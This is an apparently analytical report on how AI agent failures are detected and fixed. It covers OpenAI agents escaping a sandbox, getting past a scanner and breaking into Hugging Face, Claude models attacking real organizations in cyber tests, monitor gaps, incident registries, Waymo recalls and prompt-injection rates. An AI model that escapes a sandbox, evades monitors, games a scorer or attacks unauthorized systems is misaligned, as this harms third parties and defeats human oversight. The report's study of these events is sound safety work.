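| Replit's agent, July 2025; Cursor, Lovable | The customer, almost at once | Rollout began within days | Probably, where the databases are separate | One live database, later restored | Posts by the customer and the chief executive |
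| Comet, July 2025; other AI browsers | Brave, a competitor | First fix 2 days, second 19 days | No; both incomplete | None known | Brave's dated account, with a correction |
| ChatGPT's research agent, February 2025; Google's version | Radware | About seven weeks, then 81 days for the second report | First fix: no. Second: unclear | None known | Two accounts by Radware |
| OpenClaw, November 2025; no commercial launch | Security companies and users | Often days at the source; up to each user after that | Only for users who update | More than 200 emails in the best-known case | Public code, a CVE entry, the user's posts |
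| GPT-4o update, April 2025; other chatbots | Users, after some testers' doubts | Four days to the start of the rollback | Yes for that version; milder flattery remained | Unknown | Two accounts by OpenAI, including its reasons for launching |

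## Failures inside the laboratories

In 2026, agents under test at OpenAI and Anthropic broke into the computers of organizations that had never agreed to take part. The testing model above doesn't allow for this, because in it each week of testing removes some danger and adds none. The model assumes that a failure a company finds during its own tests is easy to fix, since there are no customers to compensate, and staff have the complete logs and can stop the agent whenever they like.

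### OpenAI's long-running model

OpenAI's best example of the launch-and-patch cycle working is a model that it paused after internal use and later restored. OpenAI built it to work alone for very long periods, and announced around May 2026 that the model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a famous problem in geometry. OpenAI runs its agents in sandboxes, which are isolated computers that limit what the agents can reach. Earlier models stopped and returned to the user when they hit one of those limits, but this model often kept trying.

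One failure happened during a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI staff told the agent to post its results only to the company's Slack, but the contest's instructions said to post them on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The agent spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox and then posted to GitHub. OpenAI quickly closed the post, but other contestants had already seen it, and six successive record-breaking entries cite it. One came from Anthropic's Opus 4.7, which another company was testing. The leak seems to have harmed nobody, but if the post had contained private data, closing it would have been too late to protect that data.

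In another case, the agent tried to obtain private solutions that other systems had submitted to the same problem. When a scanner blocked it, it got around the scanner and told the user it was doing so. Each step could look acceptable on its own, so OpenAI built the new monitor to judge the whole run.

OpenAI also turned the failures into tests, and found that when the model did better on them, it also behaved more safely in real use. In the replay described earlier, OpenAI rated the missed actions as low severity, which seems too low for at least one. The agent had issued a command that would have killed every process it was allowed to kill on its machine, and the command did nothing only because it timed out.

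By the time OpenAI published its account on 20 July, the model had been back in limited use for several weeks without any serious breach of the safeguards. The account doesn't date the first failure or the pause, so outsiders can't calculate how long the problems took to detect. But staff found them while few people had access, which is how internal deployment should work.

On the day that account appeared, OpenAI's security team was discovering that the company's agents had broken into Hugging Face during a test. OpenAI had deliberately left its new deployment safeguards off for that test.

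### OpenAI and Hugging Face

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can find and exploit software vulnerabilities. OpenAI ran it with reduced safeguards to measure its models' maximum capabilities. The agents had no direct internet access, but they could download software through a shared internal service. Most of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. GPT-5.6 Sol was responsible for roughly 5% of the activity, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026).

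The following dates come from the technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August and from Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During training, an agent leaves a note on the shared service asking other agents for a missing file |
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet through the service; around this time, an OpenAI team notices an agent using the notes and forbidden internet access |
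| 26 June | Agents gain administrator control of the service |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert; staff trace it to ExploitGym and advise that the run need not stop |
| 4–5 July | The service goes down under heavy agent activity; staff discover the agents' control and take it offline |
| 5–6 July | OpenAI makes fixes, rebuilds the service and reports a vulnerability to its maker, JFrog |
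| 7 July | OpenAI restarts its cybersecurity tests |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet by a new route |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion without knowing who was responsible |
| 19 July | Another alert leads OpenAI to begin stopping the tests |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the intrusion and tells Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI publishes its first account |

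The alert on 27 June gave OpenAI its best chance to prevent the break-in. It came about a day after the agents took control of the service and two weeks before they entered Hugging Face. The responders already knew that agents were using the service as a message board and a route to other parts of the network. OpenAI's report does not explain why they advised letting the run continue. They may have thought this behaviour was expected in a hacking test. Staff took the service offline eight days later, only after it had stopped working.

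The July fix removed a login credential that the agents had shared, blocked the vulnerable routes, and limited what agents could request. Three attempts to reach outside addresses failed on 6 July, but about 35 hours later the agents were back on the internet. The company had closed only the routes it knew about, as Perplexity had in its first repair of Comet.

Rebuilding the service erased the agents' notes, but it did not change the model's tendency to look for other routes, which OpenAI had accidentally encouraged. The agents that found the new way to exchange messages ran on a model that OpenAI had trained while the old message board was operating. During that training, agents had sometimes earned rewards for getting answers by forbidden means.

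One team saw in May that the agents were communicating through the service, and responders saw it in June, but the leaders who handled the July repair didn't realise this had happened or why it mattered. OpenAI acknowledged in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that some of the early signs should have led to an earlier response.

### Working out the detection lags

The technical report gives many times to the minute, so it is possible to calculate how long each stage lasted:

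| From | To | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Agents take control of the service, 26 June | Alert on 27 June | About a day |
| Rebuilt service goes online, 6 July | Agents reach the internet again, 8 July | 47 hours |
| Agents reach the internet again, 8 July | Alert on 19 July | 11½ days |
| Agents first extract secrets from Hugging Face, 11 July | Hugging Face notices, probably 13–15 July | 2 to 5 days |
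| Agents first extract secrets from Hugging Face, 11 July | OpenAI makes the connection, 20 July | About 9 days |
| Alert at 12:03 UTC on 19 July | OpenAI begins stopping the tests at 17:37 | 5 hours 34 minutes |

These figures depend on what counts as the start. In July, The Decoder reported that at least a week had passed between the first problem and OpenAI's realisation that its models were responsible. The lag was 69 days if counted from the agents' first request to one another in May. Even when the lag is long, people may have discovered the problem early. Those able to stop this run had learned of the problem by 27 June but misjudged it.

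Hugging Face found the intrusion first. It wrote on Thursday 16 July that it had detected the attack "earlier this week", after the attacker had moved through its systems over a weekend. Agents had run their own commands on 41 of its servers and downloaded four private code repositories, but Hugging Face found no sign that they had tampered with the models and data it hosts for the public. It closed the vulnerabilities, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced the stolen credentials and told the police. It also improved its alerts so that a serious warning would reach someone within minutes on any day, which suggests the weekend had delayed its response.

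Its investigators had more than 17,000 recorded events to analyse. They first tried leading commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the work because the logs were full of attack commands. The investigators then switched to GLM-5.2, a model with published weights, which they could run on their own machines. A smaller victim might not have had the hardware or staff to do this.

OpenAI learned of its own involvement partly by luck. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the attack had affected its data. The alert on 19 July was about agents attacking OpenAI's own systems, which had played no part in the Hugging Face break-in. While investigating that alert, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already done so because of the attack (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a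 timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*). If the agents had stopped on 13 July, OpenAI might have taken much longer to find out.

In the five and a half hours after that alert, agents read 956 secrets stored in OpenAI's cloud systems, took full control of one of its machines and created an administrator account. If the 30-minute rule that OpenAI later adopted had applied to this alert and staff had responded at once, the tests would have stopped at about 12:33, before the agents started reading the secrets at around 14:43.

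OpenAI had shut down the workloads using the research model and related models by 23 July. It found another copy on 29 July and shut that down too. It later slowed some of its training.

### What outside investigators found

OpenAI invited METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, to study how the agents had behaved. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), estimates that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep separate, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

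OpenAI's first account described the agents as trying to steal test solutions, but Wijk and colleagues concluded that most of them were trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. Within hours, the agents had found a general way to produce the right answers by cheating, but they had read the published paper on ExploitGym, which led them to expect the scorer to reject answers obtained that way. OpenAI's version of the test did not check for cheating, and the agents attacked another company for days without raising their scores.

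Faulty test questions contributed to this. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, some of which may be impossible. Those tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Impossible questions lower every agent's score, and they may also lead a very persistent agent to look for a way out of the test.

The investigation was unusually open but still limited. The three investigators spent six days on OpenAI's premises and took no payment, though they used about $400,000 of free access to its models. They had roughly 1,300 transcripts, which was far too much text to read, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents that they described as "often-unreliable". OpenAI chose the dates they could examine and could remove confidential information from their report. Wijk and colleagues admitted that, while editing the report,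 they had considered that it might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, but they stood by their conclusions.

Their remit excluded the events in May, OpenAI's safeguards and its response. For the decision on 27 June, outsiders therefore have only OpenAI's account.

### The hundredfold reduction

After the incident, OpenAI built a test to measure how often a model tries to compromise the systems around it while attempting ExploitGym. OpenAI found that the rate could fall more than 100-fold when the model ran with ChatGPT's harness and system prompt. It reported a similar reduction with the harness and instructions from Codex, its coding agent.

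This is good evidence that a company can make the same model much safer without retraining it. The version of GPT-5.6 that customers use is therefore probably less dangerous than the attack on Hugging Face suggests. But OpenAI described the Codex results as preliminary, and it changed the harness and the instructions together, so its figures don't show how much each contributed.

A hundredfold reduction may also be too small when thousands of agents run at once. If 7 agents had joined the attack instead of 700, one of them could still have found a way in. According to Greenblatt, a single agent found Hugging Face credentials and later designed an upload that made the company's servers reveal files, and hundreds of others were using the technique within hours. But seven agents would have had far less help from one another, so they might have failed.

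OpenAI also estimates that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This seems plausible, because the agents were often frank in their written reasoning. But OpenAI had already used what it learned from the incident to improve its detection of this kind of behaviour, and it may be worse at detecting a new kind. An alert also helps only if someone stops the run in response, and nobody did so after the alert on 27 June.

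Before this incident, OpenAI had monitors of this kind on most of its internal coding agents and many of its largest training runs. It had not extended them to these tests, even though the models in the tests had fewer safeguards and were instructed to attack software. A monitor would have been most useful once the sandbox failed, though the sandbox may have made one seem unnecessary.

### Telling the victims and the public

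OpenAI told Hugging Face on the day it made the connection and told the public a day later. Its first public statement did not mention the signs in May or the advice on 27 June. OpenAI (2026) updated the statement on 28 and 29 July, disclosing in the first update that agents had used accounts on four other services during the attack.

Helen Toner of Georgetown University said that OpenAI should share "far more details" (Forlini, 2026, *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details*). Fortune (2026) contrasted the 23-page report that Hugging Face published in late July with the seven bullet points that OpenAI added to its post. OpenAI described the earlier activity at a security conference on 5 August and published the full technical report on 26 August, 36 days after its first account. Although a careful investigation takes time, OpenAI's staff had known about the 27 June alert since that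 day.

### Anthropic searches its records

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to examine its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs. The review found six in which a Claude model had gained unauthorized access to real systems. Four of the six involved the same organization, so Anthropic counted three incidents.

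The tests came from Irregular, a company that builds cybersecurity exercises. Claude had to break into a fictional company's computers and retrieve a piece of hidden information. It was told that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, it was connected to the internet. In each incident it ended up attacking a real organization.

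In the four runs that hit the same organization, the fictional company shared its name with a real website. Opus 4.7 took credentials from the real company and reached several hundred rows of customer or business data ("production data", in Anthropic's words). It eventually recognised that the company was real but continued. In another run, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

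In the third incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful software package on PyPI, the public library from which programmers install Python code. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company that downloads new packages to scan them for malware. Claude used credentials from that system to get further into the company's infrastructure. In its written reasoning, Claude had noted that publishing the package would be wrong on the real internet, but it decided that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers' calendars showed 2026.

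PyPI's automatic defences removed the package within about an hour, with no information that it came from an AI company's test. The earliest of the three incidents happened in April, but Anthropic did not find it until 24 July, 85 to 114 days later. The evidence had been in Anthropic's records for months before anyone looked for it, and the search took only two days.

Occasional manual checks would probably have missed it. Staff who read 10,000 of the 141,006 transcripts at random would have had only about a 36% chance of seeing any of the six runs. The runs lasted between roughly 10 and 34 hours, so there would have been plenty of time to catch it with live monitoring.

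Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests on 23 July, the first day of the review. On 27 July it told Irregular and tried to contact the three affected organizations. It had reached two of them by the time it published its account on 30 July, and neither had noticed anything. Anthropic contrasted its "proactive review" with OpenAI's case, in which the victim had already detected the attack. However, the review began two days after OpenAI's announcement, and if that announcement had come later or not at all, the organizations might still not know.

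### A fourth incident and a changed explanation

The first search missed a set of transcripts from runs with internet access. Anthropic found them in August while collecting transcripts for METR's planned review. They contained a fourth incident, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems in January 2026, six to eight months earlier.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to cybersecurity. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, which Claude then examined. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity. That is reassuring, although Anthropic relied on one of its own models to recognise bad behaviour by others.

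Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published on 9 September, also revised the company's July explanation of the incidents. Anthropic had described them as closer to operational failures, in which Claude attacked real systems because it mistook them for part of an exercise. It now thought that Claude had interpreted the evidence in ways that justified continuing, and had pursued its task recklessly. Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said it believed.

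The new explanation rested partly on an experiment in which researchers restarted Mythos 5 from points in the original run and changed the evidence it saw. When they made it clearer that the internet was real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but behaved much the same, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. In a similar test, Opus 4.7 went ahead with the attack much less often when researchers added hints that nobody had authorized it. The internal research model had looked like the best behaved of the three in July, but it continued the attack in most of its reruns, so its original decision to stop may have been luck.

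These results affect which fix to choose. If Claude had simply been mistaken, Anthropic could have fixed most of the problem by disconnecting the tests from the internet and writing clearer instructions. Clearer instructions might well have stopped Opus 4.7, but fixing Mythos 5's behavior apparently also required changing the model itself.

Anthropic's checks before release had not revealed behaviour this severe, so it built new ones based on the incidents, as OpenAI had done with its long-running model. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 case, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. That is a large improvement, but either model would still pose a serious risk if a company connected it to the internet by accident.

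The newer models took harmful actions only after stating that their environment was simulated, which was true in this test. On the real internet they might behave better, or they might again conclude, this time wrongly, that they were in a simulation. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported that in its own separate testing, Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the institute and Anthropic disagree about why newer models do better. Their training may have improved, or they may be detecting that they are being tested.

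Anthropic also tested its monitors on the old transcripts. Its new live monitors, which can block an action, reliably caught the behaviour. Another set of new monitors, which reads transcripts afterwards, missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat everything as simulated. A company that searches its records with such a monitor could therefore miss its most serious case.

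METR agreed to investigate all four incidents for an initial eight weeks. The agreement lets it examine transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and allows Anthropic's employees to share confidential information with it. In October, *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026) reported that METR's researchers had received the same access to internal systems as staff. These terms are broader than those METR had at OpenAI, which chose the dates and excluded its own response from the investigation.

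### How the failures came to light

| Failure | Who found it | Detection lag |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's long-running model | OpenAI, during limited internal use | Not published |
| Hugging Face intrusion | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | 2 to 5 days for Hugging Face, about 9 for OpenAI |
| Three incidents at Anthropic | Anthropic, after OpenAI's disclosure | 85 to 114 days for the earliest |
| Fourth incident at Anthropic | Anthropic, while gathering transcripts for METR | Six to eight months |

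The agents at Hugging Face took thousands of actions in a few days and attacked a company with its own security team. The agents in Anthropic's tests mostly used simple techniques against organizations that were not watching closely, and they did not crash Anthropic's own systems. These failures took much longer to find but were not necessarily less harmful. In its September assessment, Anthropic disclosed that Opus 4.7 had downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records, which the July account had not mentioned.

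Other laboratories and testing companies run similar exercises, and Anthropic urged them to search their records too. In August METR (2026) reported that an initial scan of its tests had found no evidence of agents hacking outsiders. Anthropic's first scan missed an incident, so a clean initial result is only modest evidence that nothing happened. An organization that has never searched has even less reason for confidence, particularly since two of Anthropic's victims didn't know anything had happened.

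## What incident registries and recall records can count

Several organizations now collect reports of AI failures from many companies. But calculating how often agents fail also requires knowing how much people used them. In the email example, the engineer found 31 damaged inboxes. The agent failed one in 10,000 customers if 310,000 had asked it to clear out duplicates, but one in ten if only 310 had.

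### The Agent Incident Registry

*The Agent Incident Registry* covers agents specifically. Its compilers searched 17 kinds of source, including security advisories, companies' own disclosures, academic papers, press reports and court records, and stopped adding events on 5 September 2026. They found 602 candidates and merged 115 duplicates, leaving 487 records. Each record needed a retrievable source and a quotation from it establishing the event. They set aside another 52 leads that had no such source. One person decided the labels and a second checked them all, but the second could see the first's choices, so the check did not measure how often two people working independently would agree.

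The compilers counted harm as real only if an actual person or organization suffered a consequence, so a researcher's demonstration on a live product usually doesn't count. They also recorded how each event came to light:

| Kind of record | Records | With real harm |
|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempted attack in actual use | 110 | 92 |
| No-adversary failure | 92 | 87 |
| Flaw disclosed responsibly | 199 | 2 |
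| Researchers' demonstration | 86 | 3 |

In 336 of the 487 records, the agent ran on generative AI and took the harmful action itself. In some of the others, a person acted on what an AI had written. Of the 336, 81 (24%) involved real harm.

The 24% mostly depends on who publishes what, so it isn't the chance that an agent's failure hurts someone. Researchers who report a flaw responsibly usually do so before anyone has exploited it, which is why only 2 of those 199 records involve harm. Failures without an adversary tend to become public because somebody lost something. If a user stops an agent that has started deleting the wrong folder, the user probably won't publicize it. The fact that 87 of the 92 recorded no-adversary failures involve harm therefore doesn't mean that 95% of all such failures do.

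One research website supplied 75 of the 336 records, and none of those 75 involved real harm. Excluding that site raises the share of records involving real harm from 24% to 31%, and excluding the ten largest sources raises it to 40%. The share depends on which sources are included, even though the agents are equally dangerous in each case.

The records also differ enormously in scale, but each counts once. One covers software with more than 30,000 downloads, and another covers an experiment that ran code on 16 people's machines without their consent.

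Too few sources stated whether the damage could be reversed or how much money the victims lost, so the compilers left both out of their analysis. This is the most important gap for judging whether failures stay small, because it means the registry can't show what share of them were recoverable. The registry is nearly as weak on fixes and safeguards, because in 390 of the 487 records the sources did not reveal how any safeguard had performed.

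The compilers work for Anaconda, which sells security products for agents, and they acknowledge the conflict of interest. It could have affected which events they looked for and how they labelled them. But they repeatedly warn against treating their figures as failure rates, even though that interpretation would probably help sales most.

The registry is more useful for finding gaps in tests, which only requires knowing that a kind of failure happens. The compilers compared their records with InjecAgent, a set of 1,054 test cases for agents, all of which involve an attacker's hidden instructions. Replit's agent deleted a customer's database during a code freeze, and an agent could pass every InjecAgent case and still do the same.

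### Autonomy and harm

Among the same 336 records, the share with real harm rises from 8% for assistants to 54% for fully autonomous agents. The groups contain different mixes of records, so this rise is not good evidence on its own that independence makes agents dangerous. The third column below gives the share of each group that were either attacks in actual use or failures without an adversary, the two kinds of record in which harm is usually real.

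| Agent's independence in the event | Records | Attacks in use and no-adversary failures | Real harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant | 83 | 8% | 8% |
| Acts after approval | 25 | 8% | 8% |
| Semi-autonomous | 169 | 31% | 24% |
| Fully autonomous | 59 | 56% | 54% |

The last two columns are nearly the same. Few of the assistants' records involve harm, largely because 57 of the 83 are responsibly disclosed flaws. If researchers published another 100 harmless demonstrations against fully autonomous agents, the share of those agents' records that involve harm would fall from 54% to 20%, even if no agent had become safer.

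The compilers also recalculated the shares for all 487 records as though every group had the same mix of disclosures. Most of the pattern disappeared, with shares of 42%, 41%, 34% and 45%. But some of these figures depend on only one or two records. They also don't show that autonomy is safe, because registries usually have no record of the failures that human approval prevents, such as when a request for approval stops an agent from deleting a database.

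### Larger databases

Two better-known collections, the AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor, cover AI of every kind. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) reports 1,460 incidents in the first, and 9,218 incidents plus 5,312 hazards in the second. The OECD probably hasn't found six times as many real events, because the two collections group articles differently. Volunteers send articles to the AI Incident Database, and human editors decide which ones describe the same incident. The OECD's monitor uses language models to sort the news and groups articles in four-day windows, so it can count a report that appears a week late as a second incident.

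Mengesha and colleagues used the OECD's monitor and the AI Incident Database to estimate how often chatbots had encouraged self-harm, or failed to discourage it, in conversations with Americans. The OECD's monitor had 77 matching entries for 2025, but only three individual cases remained after the researchers removed duplicates and general articles about the problem. In the AI Incident Database, the estimated number of harmful conversations rose from 2 in 2024 to at least 10,014 in 2025. Almost all of the increase came from two entries that described widespread behaviour rather than single events.

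Many failures never reach either database. Someone has to notice the harm, recognise that AI caused it, keep a record and tell somebody. The database then has to pick up the report, and the event has to fit its definition. If half the failures that reached each of these six stages got through it, fewer than 2% would end up in the database. In practice the losses are uneven, because dramatic events with articulate, English-speaking victims get through more easily.

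Even when a registry records a failure, its explanation may be outdated. The OECD monitor's entry *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* covers the intrusions at three organizations in one record. Its AI-generated summary attributes them to misconfigured test environments, close to the explanation Anthropic later revised.

### How a few failures could cause most of the harm

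The MIT AI Incident Tracker rates the severity of events in the AI Incident Database from 0 to 5. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (Giudici, Sarabia and Vei, 2026) analysed its ratings for 1,498 incidents. For direct financial harm, 1,166 incidents (78%) were rated 1, and only 10 were rated 5.

Most recorded incidents did little direct financial damage, but the ratings can't be used to work out which incidents caused most of the total, because the scale doesn't define how much worse a 5 is than a 4. If each step up the scale meant twice the damage, the ten worst incidents together would have caused about a seventh as much as the 1,166 mild ones, but if each step meant ten times the damage, they would have caused about 86 times as much.

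For this reason, Giudici and colleagues measure how unevenly incidents are spread across the severity levels instead of adding up the ratings. Environmental harm is the most concentrated category, probably because so many of its incidents have low ratings. The result therefore doesn't mean that a few environmental disasters caused most of the damage, and Giudici and colleagues caution that a high concentration score does not indicate greater severity.

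In a hypothetical set of 1,000 failures, 990 cost the victim $1,000 each, nine cost $100,000 each, and one costs $50 million. That one failure causes 96% of the total damage. Someone who had seen only the other 999 would estimate the average loss at about $1,900, but the average across all 1,000 is about $52,000.

Statisticians often describe losses like these with a power law, in which the chance of a loss larger than x is proportional to x^−α. If α is greater than 1, the costliest 1% of failures account for 0.01^(1 − 1/α) of the total loss, which is about 5% if α is 3 and 46% if α is 1.2. If α is 1 or less, the average loss tends to keep rising as the sample grows, because larger samples include losses big enough to raise it. To estimate α for agents, researchers would need the loss figures that the registry's compilers could not get.

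A small sample can easily miss the failure that matters most. If one harmful failure in 1,000 is a disaster, there is an 83% chance that a random sample of 184, the number of harmful records in the whole registry, contains none. Registries are not random samples, and reporters would be much more likely to notice a $50 million loss than a $1,000 one, so registries are more likely to include disasters that have already happened. But they provide little information about the likelihood or size of a kind of disaster that hasn't happened yet.

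### Waymo's recalls

The public record on driverless cars is much better. They are agents too, since they take actions through a machine. Reid and colleagues note that they run their own loop even though they aren't built on language models. In the United States, their operators must report certain crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the road safety regulator, which also publishes recall reports. The largest operator is Waymo, a driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet.

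Waymo owns its cars, so it can update the software on all of them without waiting for customers to install anything. A Waymo recall is often just the official record of a repair the company has already made. For example, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025), filed that May, covers 1,212 vehicles with software older than a November 2024 release.

A Waymo recall shows how an update can introduce a fault. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo's cars already had a feature that kept them from blocking buses. In August 2025, a software release changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. After the update, some cars that had stopped or were stopping for a school bus calculated that they were blocking it and drove on while its red lights were still flashing.

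Waymo's monitoring detected the first known case on 22 September, about a week after the release had reached most of the fleet. The company finished installing a fix on 17 November, 56 days later. By then its cars had received 12 traffic citations for the fault but caused no collisions. Waymo filed the recall, which covered 3,067 vehicles, on 10 December.

In November 2026, NHTSA began investigating whether Waymo's fix for school-bus violations had worked, because most of the violations had occurred after Waymo reported that every car had the update (Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*, 2026). Waymo replied that it had received no school-bus citation since March 2026 (St-Pierre, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*, 2026). Later updates may have solved the problem, or cars may have kept passing buses when nobody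 was there to issue a citation.

Waymo has had even more trouble with freeway construction. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists six cars that drove past closure signs into construction zones in Phoenix in April 2026. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had made operational changes. On 18 May, seven more cars drove between cones into closed lanes near San Francisco. Waymo restricted freeway driving again, began installing new software on 16 June and started returning to freeways on 25 June. But *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight more closed-lane events between 1 October and 6 November, and another three on 9 November.

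On 11 November, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways. Fortune reported that one car had tried to get around highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. The state's motor vehicle department called the freeway service "an imminent hazard to public safety", and Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide. On 19 November it filed two recalls, each covering all 4,488 of its vehicles. One concerned closed freeway lanes, and Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reported that Waymo was still working on a remedy. The other followed a collision and concerned officers directing traffic by hand. Waymo had finished the update for that recall on 6 November.

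The recall figure of 4,488 counts every car in the fleet, because all of them ran the affected software and so had the fault. Only eleven closed-lane events appear in the period that led to the recall.

Waymo's first fix was incomplete, as with Comet and ChatGPT's research agent. The more reliable response was to limit where the cars could go, which is equivalent to removing the email agent's delete function. On 20 April 2026, the day an unoccupied car drove into a flooded road, Waymo restricted driving in places and weather where flooding was likely, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). Waymo was still developing the permanent fix when it filed the recall in May.

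### Crashes per mile

The number of crashes alone doesn't show whether automated vehicles are becoming more dangerous. NHTSA recorded 537 reportable crashes of these vehicles in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025. Mengesha and colleagues estimate that the vehicles drove about 57 million miles in 2024 and 187 million in 2025, so the rate fell from about 9.4 crashes per million miles to about 5.4.

The mileage for 2025 is extrapolated from industry reports and Waymo's announcements, so it could be far off. But the crash rate fell unless the true mileage was about 108 million miles or less, which is 42% below the estimate. It is therefore fairly safe to conclude that the rate fell, as long as companies reported crashes the same way in both years. Most of these crashes damaged property but injured no one, so the figures are weaker evidence about serious harm.

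Waymo's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026 found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, Fortune reported. Waymo has an interest in the result, and it had to decide which human drivers were comparable. But outsiders can check the analysis against crash reports, and the difference is so large that the estimate could be off by a lot and Waymo's cars would still have fewer injury crashes.

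Even 270 million miles is too short a distance to judge Waymo's death rate with much confidence. About 1.2 people die for every 100 million miles driven in the United States, which would mean about three deaths over Waymo's distance. But a fleet as dangerous as the average human driver would have about a one-in-six chance of causing one death or none. Waymo would have to drive several times as far before its record on deaths could be nearly as convincing as its record on injuries.

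An average can also hide a particular fault. None of the eleven closed-lane events caused an injury, so they don't count against Waymo in its 82% figure, though any of them could have killed a construction worker. Waymo's claim that its cars are safer overall is therefore compatible with California's position that they should not be on freeways yet.

For these faults, encounters are a better measure of exposure than miles. To find out whether the school-bus fix worked, NHTSA would want to know how many stopped school buses the cars met before and after the update. If they met five times as many afterwards but committed only twice as many violations, the fix helped but did not solve the problem. Waymo can probably estimate those encounters from its cars' records, but its recall reports don't include them.

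### Why software agents have no equivalent

Miles driven in Phoenix are roughly comparable to one another, but an agent's tasks can differ greatly. An agent might rename a photo in one task and pay a supplier $40,000 in the next. If a company reported one failure per million tasks, its agent could be very safe, or it could mostly do low-risk tasks such as renaming photos. It would be more useful to report failures per payment made, or per task in which the agent had permission to delete files.

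Companies that host their agents could count failures from their logs, but they seldom publish the counts. Mengesha and colleagues point out that most AI systems fall outside any reporting requirement. Nobody has complete logs for software such as OpenClaw, which people run on their own computers. There is also no good human comparison, because nobody keeps national statistics on how often office assistants make mistakes such as throwing away the wrong invoice. Reid and colleagues write that researchers often disagree on how to measure even a single agent's failure rate.

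A trend in a registry is hard to interpret without a measure of use. Suppose a registry contains 20 cases of agents deleting customers' data one year and 40 the next. If agents handled ten times as many files in the second year, the failure rate fell by 80%, but if they handled only 50% more, it rose by a third. The rate might not have changed at all if reporters had become more interested in the subject.

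Publishing usage figures would solve only part of this problem. A car crash usually leaves a damaged vehicle and somebody who wants to know what happened, but an agent's failure can go unnoticed. The accountant noticed her missing invoices only because she needed one nine days later, so if the email company had published its deletion failures that first week, it would have reported none.

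## Experiments on whether fixes hold

In a laboratory, unlike in a registry, researchers know how many tasks an agent attempted, so they can measure its failure rate before and after a fix. But if they retest only the original example, they can't tell whether the fix removed just that example, a whole class of failures, or the cause, because the agent passes in all three cases.

The email company could have forbidden its agent to delete that one supplier's invoices, but this would have prevented only that one failure. It instead required the agent to ask before deleting any email with an attachment. This rule covered a class of failures, but not the deletion of similar emails without attachments. The agent was mistaking similar messages for duplicates, and only retraining could change that. Any of these fixes would have passed a test on the accountant's inbox. The company ran a better test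 of its retrained model, using reconstructions of 31 inboxes, but the failure had already happened in all of them.

### Published rates for prompt injection

Most of the published before-and-after measurements of prompt injection come from Anthropic. In 2025 it released a preview of Claude for Chrome, a browser extension that lets Claude read and act on web pages. When it opened the extension to more customers that November, it compared the preview's safeguards with new ones. An automated attacker combined techniques that already worked and had 100 attempts in each test environment. The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded.

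| Model | No safeguards | Preview's safeguards | New safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4 | 13.8% | 10.7% | 2.0% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 13.8% | 10.8% | 1.9% |
| Haiku 4.5 | 12.0% | 11.1% | 2.4% |
| Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 7.6% | 1.4% |

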